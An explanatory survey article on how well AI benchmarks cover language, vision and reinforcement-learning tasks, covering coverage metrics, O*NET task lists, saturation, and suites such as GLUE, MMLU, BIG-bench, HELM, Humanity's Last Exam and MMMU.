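# Which tasks AI benchmarks cover: language, vision and reinforcement learning

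## What does it mean for a benchmark to cover a task?

General-purpose AI can do many different kinds of task, while narrow AI is built for one, such as playing chess or ranking web search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "general-purpose" to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. European Union law likewise defines such models partly by the range of distinct tasks they can perform.

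This kind of breadth is hard to measure because nobody can test a system on everything. Evaluators instead choose some tasks, score the system on those, and treat the result as evidence about the rest. That inference is less reliable than it looks, because these systems have uneven abilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. Testing only the science questions would not have revealed the difficulty with counting.

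### Tasks, benchmarks and indices

A task is a kind of thing to be done, with an input, an expected result and a way to judge success. Three invented examples show how much tasks vary. In language, a system reads a short story in which Mara leaves her umbrella on the bus and it starts to rain, then picks the more sensible of two endings. In vision, it receives a photograph of a kitchen table and is asked how many cups are on it, and the answer key gives the correct number. In reinforcement learning, it plays the Atari game Breakout, moving the paddle in response to each new screen until the game ends. Breakout has no answer key, so the result is the final score.

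*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets, follows the computational linguist David Schlangen in distinguishing two ways to define a task. An intensional definition describes the relation between input and output; in speech recognition, the output is a transcript of the speech in the input. An extensional definition is the set of input-output pairs in a dataset. Much of the trouble with coverage arises because developers report results as performance on the task as described, when the system was scored only on the pairs in the dataset.

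A benchmark can be listed as covering a task while partly rewarding something else. In *How Do You Measure AI?*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, Kathy McKeown of Columbia University describes a common summarisation test that pairs a dataset called XSum with ROUGE, a metric that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. Some of XSum's reference summaries are unfaithful to the articles they summarise, so ROUGE can reward a model for being unfaithful too.

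A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for one or more tasks, with a scoring rule. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them, is a famous vision benchmark. A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks published and scored together, such as GLUE, which tests English language understanding, or the much larger BIG-bench. A capability tracker is a body or website that collects scores on many benchmarks over time, such as the AI Benchmarking Hub run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A composite index combines the scores on several benchmarks into a single number, by averaging them or using a more complex method.

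Communications of the ACM describes Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare the outputs of two models and vote. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Chatbot Arena has no set list of tasks, so the mix of tasks depends on what its users bring.

### Two senses of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Developers use it, among other things, to refine language models after their initial training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to maths problems.

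Reinforcement learning is a training method, but the term also names a family of tests in which a system acts in an environment. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, note that researchers have often evaluated reinforcement learning algorithms on games, including Atari, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Go. The method can be used without the tests, and the tests without the method. A language model that learned mathematics through rewards is still taking a language test when it sits a maths exam. A Go program made entirely of hand-written rules uses no reinforcement learning, but it can still play the game that reinforcement learning researchers use as a test. From here on, "reinforcement learning task" means a task in which a system acts step by step in an environment and evaluators score the outcome, however the system was built.

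*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) makes a useful distinction between environments and tasks. An environment contains the relevant objects and the rules by which they interact. A task describes states of the environment that the system should bring about or avoid. On the same chessboard, for example, an evaluator can set the task of winning, or of holding a draw from a poor position. The distinction affects how people count the tasks in a benchmark. A suite of fifty video games has fifty environments, but if the aim in every game is to collect as many points as possible, it is not obvious whether the suite tests fifty tasks or one. Thórisson and colleagues pair each task with its environment and call the pair a "task-environment", so the suite has fifty task-environments.

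### Three ways a list can go wrong

A hypothetical small public library wants to know how much of its staff's work a general-purpose system could do. The staff log their hours for a month, find six tasks in the log, and run the system on a ready-made list of ten tests.

| Task in the log | Share of staff hours | Tests on the list | System's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering readers' questions | 30% | 5 | 90% |
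| Cataloguing a book from a photograph of its title page | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| Writing letters and notices | 10% | 2 | 90% |
| Spotting misplaced books in a photograph of a shelf | 10% | 1 | 40% |
| Ordering stock through a supplier's website | 20% | 0 | none |
| Settling disputes over fines by telephone | 10% | 0 | none |

The plain average over the ten tests is 75%.

Coverage is the share of a stated list of tasks that a benchmark tests at least once. Here the benchmark tests four of six tasks, so its coverage is 67%, or 70% if the tasks are weighted by hours. It omits the two interactive tasks, where each step depends on what the website or the caller does next, so the 75% doesn't measure performance on either.

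Representativeness is how closely the mix of tasks in a test matches the mix in the population it stands for. Readers' questions take up 30% of the hours but half of the tests, and the system is good at them. Weighting the four covered tasks by hours instead lowers the score to about 69%. For the library's work as a whole, the score could be anywhere from 48%, if the system fails at ordering and disputes altogether, to 78%, if it handles both perfectly.

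Two tasks are distinct if success on one does not guarantee success on the other. Suppose the five tests of readers' questions are multiple-choice quizzes in five school subjects, and every system that does well in history also does well in the other four. Then the five results give roughly as much information as one. Counting the quizzes once gives an average of 65% over the remaining six tests.

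The repairs interfere with each other. Once the five quizzes are cut to one, readers' questions make up a sixth of the list, about 17%, but 30% of the hours, so the library now underweights them instead of overweighting them. It is more sensible to choose tests that are distinct and then take the weights from the log. Using a plain average is also a choice of weights, because it weights each task by its number of tests.

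It is difficult to tell which tests are distinct. Thórisson and colleagues compare AI with aircraft design, where an engineer knows how changing the wind speed in a simulation affects the aircraft, and can pick tests that differ in known ways. They argue that AI has no comparable theory of how tasks relate to each other, so researchers select tasks case by case.

Some benchmark designers now work on coverage and redundancy explicitly. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) tests data agents, which are programs that analyze data from plain-language descriptions. Its designers identified 433 data science skills and assembled 344 tasks that together use all of them. They selected 102 real tasks from the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group for maximal diversity of skills and generated the other 242. The average task uses 23.5 skills, so the average skill appears in about nineteen tasks (344 × 23.5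 ÷ 433). This overlap is not a defect in itself, since real analyses combine many skills, but it does mean that the 344 tasks are not 344 independent pieces of evidence. The benchmark's full coverage also applies only to the skills its designers identified, so a skill they overlooked would not lower it.

### O*NET, a list from outside

A coverage figure is only as informative as the list of tasks it is measured against, and Raji and colleagues argue that the makers of supposedly general benchmarks rarely had a proper list. They reason that the tasks in a test of general ability would be chosen systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. Instead, they find "samples of convenience", tasks that a team built from whatever was easily available. They also cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had used a popular repository of machine learning datasets to seek the best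 classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

Raji and colleagues conclude that no single dataset can stand for general ability. This is a persuasive objection to treating an ImageNet score as a measure of "visual understanding". It is much weaker against a claim such as "these tests cover 60 of the 332 activities on this published list", which is far narrower and which a reader can check.

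For paid work, such a list exists in O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations, their tasks and the activities that different occupations share. It has five levels that matter for benchmarks.

| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | about 1,000 | Adult basic education instructor |
| Task statement | 18,838 | Observe and evaluate students' work to determine progress and make suggestions for improvement |
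| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Evaluate student work |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Assess student capabilities, needs, or performance |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People |

According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. Two occupations that do much the same thing therefore have separate statements for it, so counting statements overstates the number of distinct tasks. Detailed work activities address this by describing work in terms that several occupations share. For example, the activity "Evaluate student work" covers 115 task statements from 55 occupations, according to the page of the same name on Singulariki, an independent website that presents O*NET data.

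In O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, every detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, and every intermediate activity belongs to one generalized activity. A task statement, however, can map to more than one detailed activity. In the *Tasks to DWAs* file, the instructor's statement in the table also maps to "Monitor student performance", which belongs to a different generalized activity.

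The choice of level can greatly change a coverage figure. Suppose a benchmark has 41 tests, one for each generalized activity, and each test comes from a single task statement with a single detailed activity. It covers 100% of generalized activities, 12% of intermediate ones, 2% of detailed ones and 0.2% of task statements. All four figures are correct, but the largest is more likely to appear in a press release. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of which occupations generative AI can help with, uses the 332 intermediate activities because they balance being specific with applying across occupations.

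Researchers also trim the list before they use it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started with 18,796 statements from an earlier release, covering 923 occupations. Because the study was about software agents, it used the language model GPT-4o to judge which occupations mainly involve computers and which tasks a person can finish on one. It also dropped tasks that workers rarely do and tasks that lacked a label for their place in the occupation. This left 2,131 statements from 287 occupations. A benchmark that covered all of these would cover 11% of the starting list, and the selection would still depend partly on one model's judgement about what computers can be used for.

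O*NET has some data that could be used to weight tasks so that a benchmark is representative. It marks a task as core to an occupation when the task rates at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance, and as supplemental otherwise. For many tasks, it also records how often workers do them, in seven steps from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". *Working with AI* combined the frequency and relevance data with government employment figures to estimate how often the US labour force performs each intermediate activity. Even with good weights, O*NET describes only paid work in the US, so it leaves out activities such as cooking at home unless they are part of someone's job.

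### Saturation

A benchmark that covers its task well can still become saturated, meaning that the best scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. If next year's systems all score 98% or 99% on the library's quizzes, the quizzes still cover readers' questions, but they no longer help the library choose between systems. In 2016, Thórisson and colleagues expected that even a standard battery of tests agreed on by the whole field would probably become obsolete as systems evolved, and that specialized systems built for the tests would beat it in the meantime.

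Suite-makers respond by replacing saturated tests with harder ones, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. If they replace the five quizzes with harder ones on which the same system scores 50%, its average over the ten tests falls from 75% to 55%, though the system hasn't changed. The replacements also shift the suite towards tasks that current systems do poorly. Work that systems already do well may disappear from the suite even if it takes up most of someone's hours. Any statement of what a suite covers therefore needs a date or version number.

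A saturated score also doesn't prove that systems have mastered the task. Communications of the ACM points out that a model has an advantage on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice academic questions in many subjects, if its training data contained the questions and answers, and that this advantage reflects little about its knowledge. Companies also grade and report their own results. Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen, whom the article quotes, is working on "infinity benchmarks", which draw on a growing pool of old and new test items and update earlier evaluations as the pool changes. A growing pool can include new tasks without a formal new edition of the suite, but scores from different years will come from different tests unless older systems remain available to run on the new items.

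## Which language tasks are tested?

GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, all released between 2018 and 2022, shaped how the field tests language models. They are now mainly of historical interest, because leading systems score near the maximum on the first four and newer editions have replaced HELM's original tests. But later suites reuse many of their tests and share some of their omissions.

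### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine existing English datasets, reasoning that researchers had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. In one task the system decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In three tasks it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other four test inference, which mostly means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

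Every GLUE task takes one or two sentences as input and asks for a label or a rating. To fit this format, Wang and colleagues converted a question-answering dataset into a task in which the system decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They acknowledge that the system no longer has to pick out the answer, which someone who saw "question answering" on a list of GLUE's tasks would probably expect it to do.

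GLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores. The smallest task has 146 test items and the largest has 391,000, so one item in the smallest affects the overall score about as much as 2,700 items in the largest.

GLUE also came with a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 items, which its makers wrote from a list of linguistic phenomena such as double negation and quantifiers. By July 2019 the best system had a GLUE score of 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. On the diagnostic set, where a perfect score is 1 and uninformed guessing gets about 0, systems scored only 0.42, while humans scored 0.80. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported both results in *SuperGLUE* and concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although much of its original goal remained unmet.

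SuperGLUE, the replacement for the GLUE benchmark, has eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. Its creators asked the research community to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the eligible ones on people and on a system based on BERT, a language model from Google, then dropped tasks that untrained people found too hard or that the system found too easy. In one of the eight tasks, the system reads that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and chooses whether the likelier cause is that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass.

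SuperGLUE's tasks had to be in English and solvable by most college-educated English speakers, which excluded medical notes and scientific papers. They also needed an automatic score that agreed with human judgement. Some text-generation tasks failed this requirement because metrics like ROUGE were unreliable, so SuperGLUE contains no task in which a system writes a paragraph. Raji and colleagues object that the field nonetheless treated suites like SuperGLUE as general markers of progress in language understanding. Systems were essentially at human level on SuperGLUE about a year after its release, so its scores did not stay informative for long.

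### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, thought these suites measured linguistic skill but missed most of the specialised knowledge that models learn from books and websites. Their benchmark, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school.

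Some of the 57 subjects cover the same field at different levels. Psychology, for example, appears once at high-school level and once at professional level. The supply of free questions limited the list. Hendrycks and colleagues put some subjects in a catch-all group because thousands of free questions weren't available for them.

MMLU uses only multiple-choice questions because Hendrycks and colleagues considered text generation "notoriously difficult to evaluate", with no standard metric. Its law questions therefore test whether a system can pick the correct answer, not whether it can advise a client or draft a letter. In one sample question, a salesman ignores a warning sign and is injured by an explosive that a hermit has buried in his driveway, and the system picks the correct statement about whether the salesman can recover damages.

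In 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using educated guesses where they lacked exam statistics.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU. Further gains would be hard to interpret because some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, put the error rate at about 6.5% overall and 57% in virology. A model that answered every virology question correctly could therefore score lower than one that had memorised the answer key.

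### BIG-bench

BIG-bench's organisers invited other researchers to contribute tasks. The benchmark contains 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). The topics include linguistics, childhood development, physics, social bias and software development. *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (2024) lists some of the tasks, including irony identification, logic grid puzzles, movie recommendation and Hindi question answering.

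*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a team of relevant experts reviewed these contributions, working through the tasks to check that the problems were sound and to provide a human baseline. Some tasks must have lacked a baseline, because a later subset excluded tasks without one.

An open call brings in tasks that no single team would have thought of, but the mix may represent only the interests of the people who responded. The tasks are also so varied that users choose among them. In 2021, when BIG-bench had over 160 tasks, DeepMind tested its language model Gopher on 62 of them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) explains that the team excluded tasks that tested long inputs and tasks in languages other than English, because it had trained the model mainly on English. The team kept only multiple-choice tasks in a standard file format. These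 decisions are defensible, but a "BIG-bench score" for Gopher reflects fewer than 40% of the tasks then available.

The most popular selection from BIG-bench is BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 tasks and 6,511 questions. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the filters that BIG-Bench Hard's makers applied. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or any scoring rule other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. About 11% of BIG-bench remained, and the filters favoured tasks that are easy to mark and were difficult for models of the time. The subset is therefore useful for tracking progress on known weaknesses, but it is a poor sample of BIG-bench as a whole.

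By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped including it in their reports on new models. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) found in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the old test was easier than it looked. Eight of its 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so a model could do fairly well on them by guessing. Some tasks also had shortcuts. In one about identifying shapes from drawing commands, the answer was always "triangle" when there were three commands of a certain type.

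Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one from a similar area. They revised the tasks until two Google reference models both scored below 70% on each. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% overall and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which are much lower than ordinary averages when scores are very uneven. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

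The replacement process also produced a stated list of skills, which an open call could not. Kazemi and colleagues identified eleven skills in the original 23 tasks, including temporal, causal and humour understanding, so BIG-Bench Hard covers all eleven. They added others, such as finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning.

### HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), begins with a taxonomy of what could be tested and uses it to choose tests. Each test scenario combines a task, a domain and a language, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews in English. The first edition had 16 core scenarios and seven categories of metrics, including accuracy, bias, toxicity and efficiency, which made 112 combinations of scenario and metric category. The paper also has a section on what is missing and which gaps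 to fill first.

This answers much of Raji and colleagues' complaint about samples of convenience, since readers can see what the designers wanted to test and how much of it they managed. A filled cell can still be misleading. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that HELM had a single dataset for sentiment analysis, made up of English film reviews. HELM's makers examined it closely, slightly altering reviews to see whether a model's answers changed as they should. This takes a lot of work, which is partly why there was only one dataset. Readers learn a lot from the result about how models handle film reviews, but very little about how they handle, say, complaints to an airline.

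Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a later edition, added medicine, law and machine translation, so it covers specialist material that SuperGLUE had excluded. It also includes MMLU, but only five of the 57 subjects. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) moved towards free-form answers, and only two of its scenarios are multiple choice. The software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, now refers readers to a "Maintenance Mode Policy", which suggests that HELM is no longer under very active development.

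### Humanity's Last Exam

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because models were already scoring near the maximum on MMLU and similar tests. It has 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. They submitted over 70,000 questions, and the organisers first tried each one on several leading models. Only the 13,000 or so that the models failed went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who scored them, suggested revisions and approved 2,700 for the public set. The organisers later removed faulty questions and ones that were easy to find on the web, and replaced some of them.

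The organisers had discarded the four out of five submissions that models could already handle, so low scores at launch were guaranteed. Scores below 10% were therefore weak evidence of how models would do on expert questions in general. The screening also limits what the exam covers. Every question has a definite answer that a grader can check, and 24% are multiple choice. Removing searchable questions makes the exam a better test of knowledge and reasoning, but it also means the exam doesn't test looking things up, which is one of the most common things people ask a language model to do.

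Scores have since risen a lot. In February 2026, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which includes models from September 2026, is 54.8%, give or take two points. The leaderboard also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Models at launch gave wrong answers with great confidence and had calibration errors above 80%, while the current leader's is 39%.

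It isn't clear how much higher scores can usefully go. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the exam's original paper, cites a July 2025 claim by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If that is right, a perfect chemist would score around 70% on the chemistry questions. The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they continually correct and update with harder questions from a reserve, partly because they expect models to reach the original's "noise ceiling".

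*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks the exam first among the language model benchmarks it compares, in good part because the exam is popular. Among the ten highest-ranked benchmarks, it scores best for usage but only eighth-best for separating models from each other. Even a perfect score would be evidence only of how well a model answers closed academic questions. Scale Labs adds that such a score would not by itself show that a system can do research independently.

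### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026, according to the Italian site LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). The test has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one example from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model looks at a neon sign and lists the colour of the third letter of each word. Most people would find this easy, if tedious.

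The main difference from the other tests is that a model has to get a task right every time, even when the wording or details vary slightly. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of five variants correctly, and the chances are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time, although its average score would still be 90%.

The test averages only about 27 prompts per capability, so its score for any one capability will be imprecise. Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, through a three-week competition on the data science site Kaggle. Because these questions are chosen because models fail them, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a model that scores 60% on them may well answer far more than 60% of ordinary questions correctly. LSDI cautions that a result on this set is not a complete assessment of a system's reliability, and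 notes that the announcement gave no scores comparing individual models.

### Languages other than English

GLUE and SuperGLUE test only English, and MMLU's exam questions come largely from American sources. BIG-bench includes tasks in Hindi, Kannada and Persian, but the Gopher team left these out of the selection it reported results on. HELM defines a scenario partly by its language, and Stanford CRFM has since published a separate HELM leaderboard for Arabic.

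A count of languages can greatly overstate coverage. For example, a suite could have 200 tasks in English and only one of those tasks in each of ten other languages. It would cover eleven languages but test only 210 of the 2,200 possible pairs of task and language, or under 10%. A developer could accurately call the suite multilingual while knowing almost nothing about how well the model summarises or reasons in the other ten languages.

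Translating an existing test is a way to fill in the missing pairs with little work, and the Arabic leaderboard includes a translated MMLU. But a translated test keeps the subject matter of the original. An Arabic version of a practice question for the US medical licensing exam tests whether a model can read Arabic and knows American medical practice, but not whether it could explain a prescription to a patient in Cairo or understand a dialect.

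### What people use language models for

Miller and Tang began with evidence about what people do with language models, which none of these suites did. They used a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. The survey's researchers had identified job tasks that ChatGPT might let a worker finish in half the time. Miller and Tang each grouped these tasks by theme, then discussed the groupings until they agreed on six capabilities. They checked the six against an Anthropic dataset that matches over four million Claude prompts with tasks from O*NET.

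The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all prompts, and Miller and Tang assigned each task to one or more of six capabilities. To see what developers test, they collected the benchmarks in release documents from seven companies and matched each benchmark to the capability it tests most directly. They found benchmarks for only three of the six. A wider search turned up tests for a fourth, generation.

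| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Benchmark that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance, such as writing code | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work, such as correcting homework | 58.9% | None |
| Generation, such as drafting a web page | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's creative writing section |
| Information retrieval, such as finding a price | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarization | 16.6% | MRCR |
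| Data structuring, such as reformatting references | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several capabilities. They also describe the users of one company's product, who seem to write a lot of code. Miller and Tang point out that 88% of people who use AI at work are in non-technical jobs, and suggest that developers may send more prompts each. Counting each person equally, rather than each prompt, would probably lower the share for technical assistance and raise the share for writing.

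The method has other limits. Its categories came only from job tasks that looked suitable for ChatGPT, so private uses such as planning a holiday or talking through a personal problem could not become categories. The same two people both devised the categories and sorted the tasks and benchmarks into them.

Reviewing work may not be entirely untested. Miller and Tang count modifying software to correct errors as both technical assistance and reviewing work. SWE-bench, in which a system repairs real software, plausibly tests both too, but they matched each benchmark to a single capability and put SWE-bench under technical assistance. Their finding is best understood to mean that no widely used benchmark has reviewing as its main purpose. That is still a notable gap, because reviewing was involved in over half of the use they studied.

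### Thinly tested language tasks

Benchmarks test reviewing only in a limited way. In one BIG-Bench Extra Hard task, the system reads a worked solution to a puzzle about closing brackets and finds the first mistaken step, which can be checked against an answer key. There is no such key for commenting on the tone of an email or telling a student which weakness in an essay matters most, and a good reviewer also has to know when to leave something alone.

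SuperGLUE and MMLU left out written output because they had no reliable way to score it. That doesn't explain the gap in data structuring. Converting a list of references from one citation style to another has a checkable result, and Miller and Tang class it as objective. Perhaps benchmark designers find it dull or assume that models can already do it.

Summarization benchmarks measure only part of the task. MRCR, which Miller and Tang prefer for this capability, requires a system to find planted passages in a long synthetic text and distinguish them from similar ones. This is close to retrieval, and a system could do it well without being able to identify which points in a report its reader needs. The alternative, FACTS Grounding, uses real documents and checks whether answers are faithful to them, but the judge is another AI model. Miller and Tang worry that it lacks a consistent comparison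 with human judgement.

Writing is tested somewhat better. WritingBench covers six broad domains and a hundred subdomains, and uses a grading model that was checked against human judgements. Chatbot Arena's creative writing section relies on people's votes. Neither measures how much time or effort a draft saves its user, and Miller and Tang found that hardly any benchmark for the other capabilities does either.

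Conversation is probably the largest gap. A typical item in the suites above consists of one prompt and one answer. Someone who wants help with a difficult letter may begin with a vague request, reject the first draft, remember an important fact and change their mind about the tone. The model has to ask the right questions at the right time and keep track of the changes. Miller and Tang argue that current evaluation largely neglects such clarification. A model could score 100% on MMLU without asking a single question. Some benchmarks of professional work come closer by testing longer assignments, but many of them also give full instructions at the start.

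## Which vision tasks are tested?

Computer vision researchers had a standard list of tasks long before general-purpose models could accept images. Most of those tasks require a box, a map or a set of labelled pixels as output. General-purpose models mainly produce text, so developers now test these models' vision largely by asking them questions about images.

### The classic tasks

A single photograph of a kitchen table is enough to show how the classic tasks differ.

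| Task | Output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | One label, such as "kitchen table" | Share of images with the right label |
| Object detection | A labelled box around each cup, plate and chair | Average precision |
| Semantic segmentation | A category for every pixel, such as "cup" or "wall" | Overlap with the true areas |
| Grouping | All the pixels that belong to the same object as one chosen pixel | Overlap with the true area |
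| Depth prediction | How far each part of the scene is from the camera | Error, or agreement with the true ranking |
| Surface normal prediction | The direction in which each surface faces | Agreement with the true directions |
| Tracking | In a video, the position of one cup in every frame as someone carries it | Overlap in each frame |

Detection scores depend on how much overlap counts as a hit. The usual measure of overlap divides the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose the predicted box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left. The two boxes share 80% of a box's area and together cover 120%, so the overlap is 67%. This counts as a hit at the common 50% threshold but not at 75%.

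Average precision also rewards a system for ranking its correct boxes above its wrong ones. In *Towards General Purpose Vision Systems*, Gupta, Kamath and colleagues (2021) give the example of an image with two target objects and four ranked boxes, of which the first and fourth are correct. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75.

Gupta and colleagues also separate skills, which are operations such as classification or detection, from concepts, which are things such as cars or dogs. They define a task as a set of skills applied to a set of concepts, so a benchmark can grow by adding either. A detection test that goes from 80 kinds of object to 1,000 covers many more concepts but still only one skill. They tested whether knowledge carries over between skills, for example whether a system that had learned to answer questions about muskrats could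 then locate one in a picture, and found some transfer.

### ImageNet and the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark

The best-known version of ImageNet tests one skill, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, and about 120 of them are dog breeds. Over a tenth of the score therefore depends on telling dog breeds apart, a much larger share than most uses of image recognition would justify.

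The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU among the long-running benchmarks on which leading systems match or beat people. The report's ImageNet figure is "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if any of a system's five guesses is right.

Systems that score well on ImageNet can do worse on other kinds of pictures of the same objects. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) lists a specialist classifier whose first guess is right for 90.9% of ImageNet's photographs but 74.2% of sketches of the same kinds of object.

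Google researchers released the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark in 2019 to test a wider range of tasks. Its 19 tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs of things like pets and flowers, specialist images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and structured scenes in which the system counts objects or judges distances. The system learns each task from 1,000 labelled examples, and its overall score is its average across all 19 tasks.

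The designers turned every task into classification to keep one format. In the distance task, for example, the system picks a distance range for the nearest vehicle, which is easier than the classic task of estimating depth across the whole scene. GLUE similarly converts question answering into a yes-or-no task.

### Questions about images

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question and replies in text. Gupta and colleagues explain that this was attractive because most earlier vision systems needed a separate output component for each task, so adding a task meant changing the system. To add a task here, an evaluator only has to write a new prompt. The test also works on any chatbot that accepts images, including commercial ones whose inner workings are secret.

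The benchmark suites MMBench and MMMU, both from 2023, mostly use multiple-choice questions. MEGA-Bench (2024) allows many kinds of written answer, and General-Bench (2025) also covers data other than images and text.

| Suite | Size | How its makers chose the tasks | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 20 abilities, about 3,000 questions | They wrote a taxonomy of perception and reasoning, then collected questions for each ability | Multiple choice |
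| MMMU | 30 university subjects, about 11,500 questions | Students collected questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks | Mostly multiple choice |
| MEGA-Bench | 505 tasks, about 8,000 items | Sixteen annotators added tasks to a shared taxonomy | Numbers, phrases, code, coordinates and other text |
| General-Bench | Over 700 tasks, about 325,000 items | They gathered tasks by skill across images, video, audio, 3D and language | Each task's original format, including formats other than text |

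The sizes of these suites aren't directly comparable because each suite counts something different. MMBench counts abilities, such as recognising an object's location or reading text in an image. MMMU counts academic subjects, so doubling its 30 subjects would add many new concepts but few new visual skills. General-Bench's total includes tasks that don't involve images.

MMBench makes guessing less likely to succeed by presenting each question several times with the options in a different order, and it gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets a question right 25% of the time in an ordinary test, but gets it right in all four orders only about 0.4% of the time.

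MMMU tests university-level knowledge as well as vision. In a typical item, the model might have to read limits from a table and use them to solve an engineering problem. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% in February 2026, compared with 88.6% for the best human experts, so MMMU is close to saturation.

It's hard to tell how much of a score like this comes from seeing the image. Ramachandran and colleagues note that some question-answering benchmarks mainly measure language ability. A model may answer a circuit problem without using the diagram because it knows which answer is common in such problems. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning the test with blank images. Any score well above chance must then come from something other than the picture.

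MEGA-Bench covers 505 tasks but has only about 16 items for each, so one item moves a task's score by around six points. The overall average is fairly reliable, but a claim that a model is good at any one task rests on very little evidence.

Leading models still make many mistakes on newer vision tests. Scale Labs and a startup called Elorian built Humanity's Sixth Sense from 288 still scenes and 234 video clips. A Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), gives example questions, such as whether a car will fit between two parked cars, or who in a room holds unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and the median model scored 30.9%. The test's makers analysed over 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% to perception errors and only 5% to faulty logic. That split may be less clear than it sounds, since someone has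 to decide whether a model that misjudged the space between the cars saw it wrongly or reasoned about it badly.

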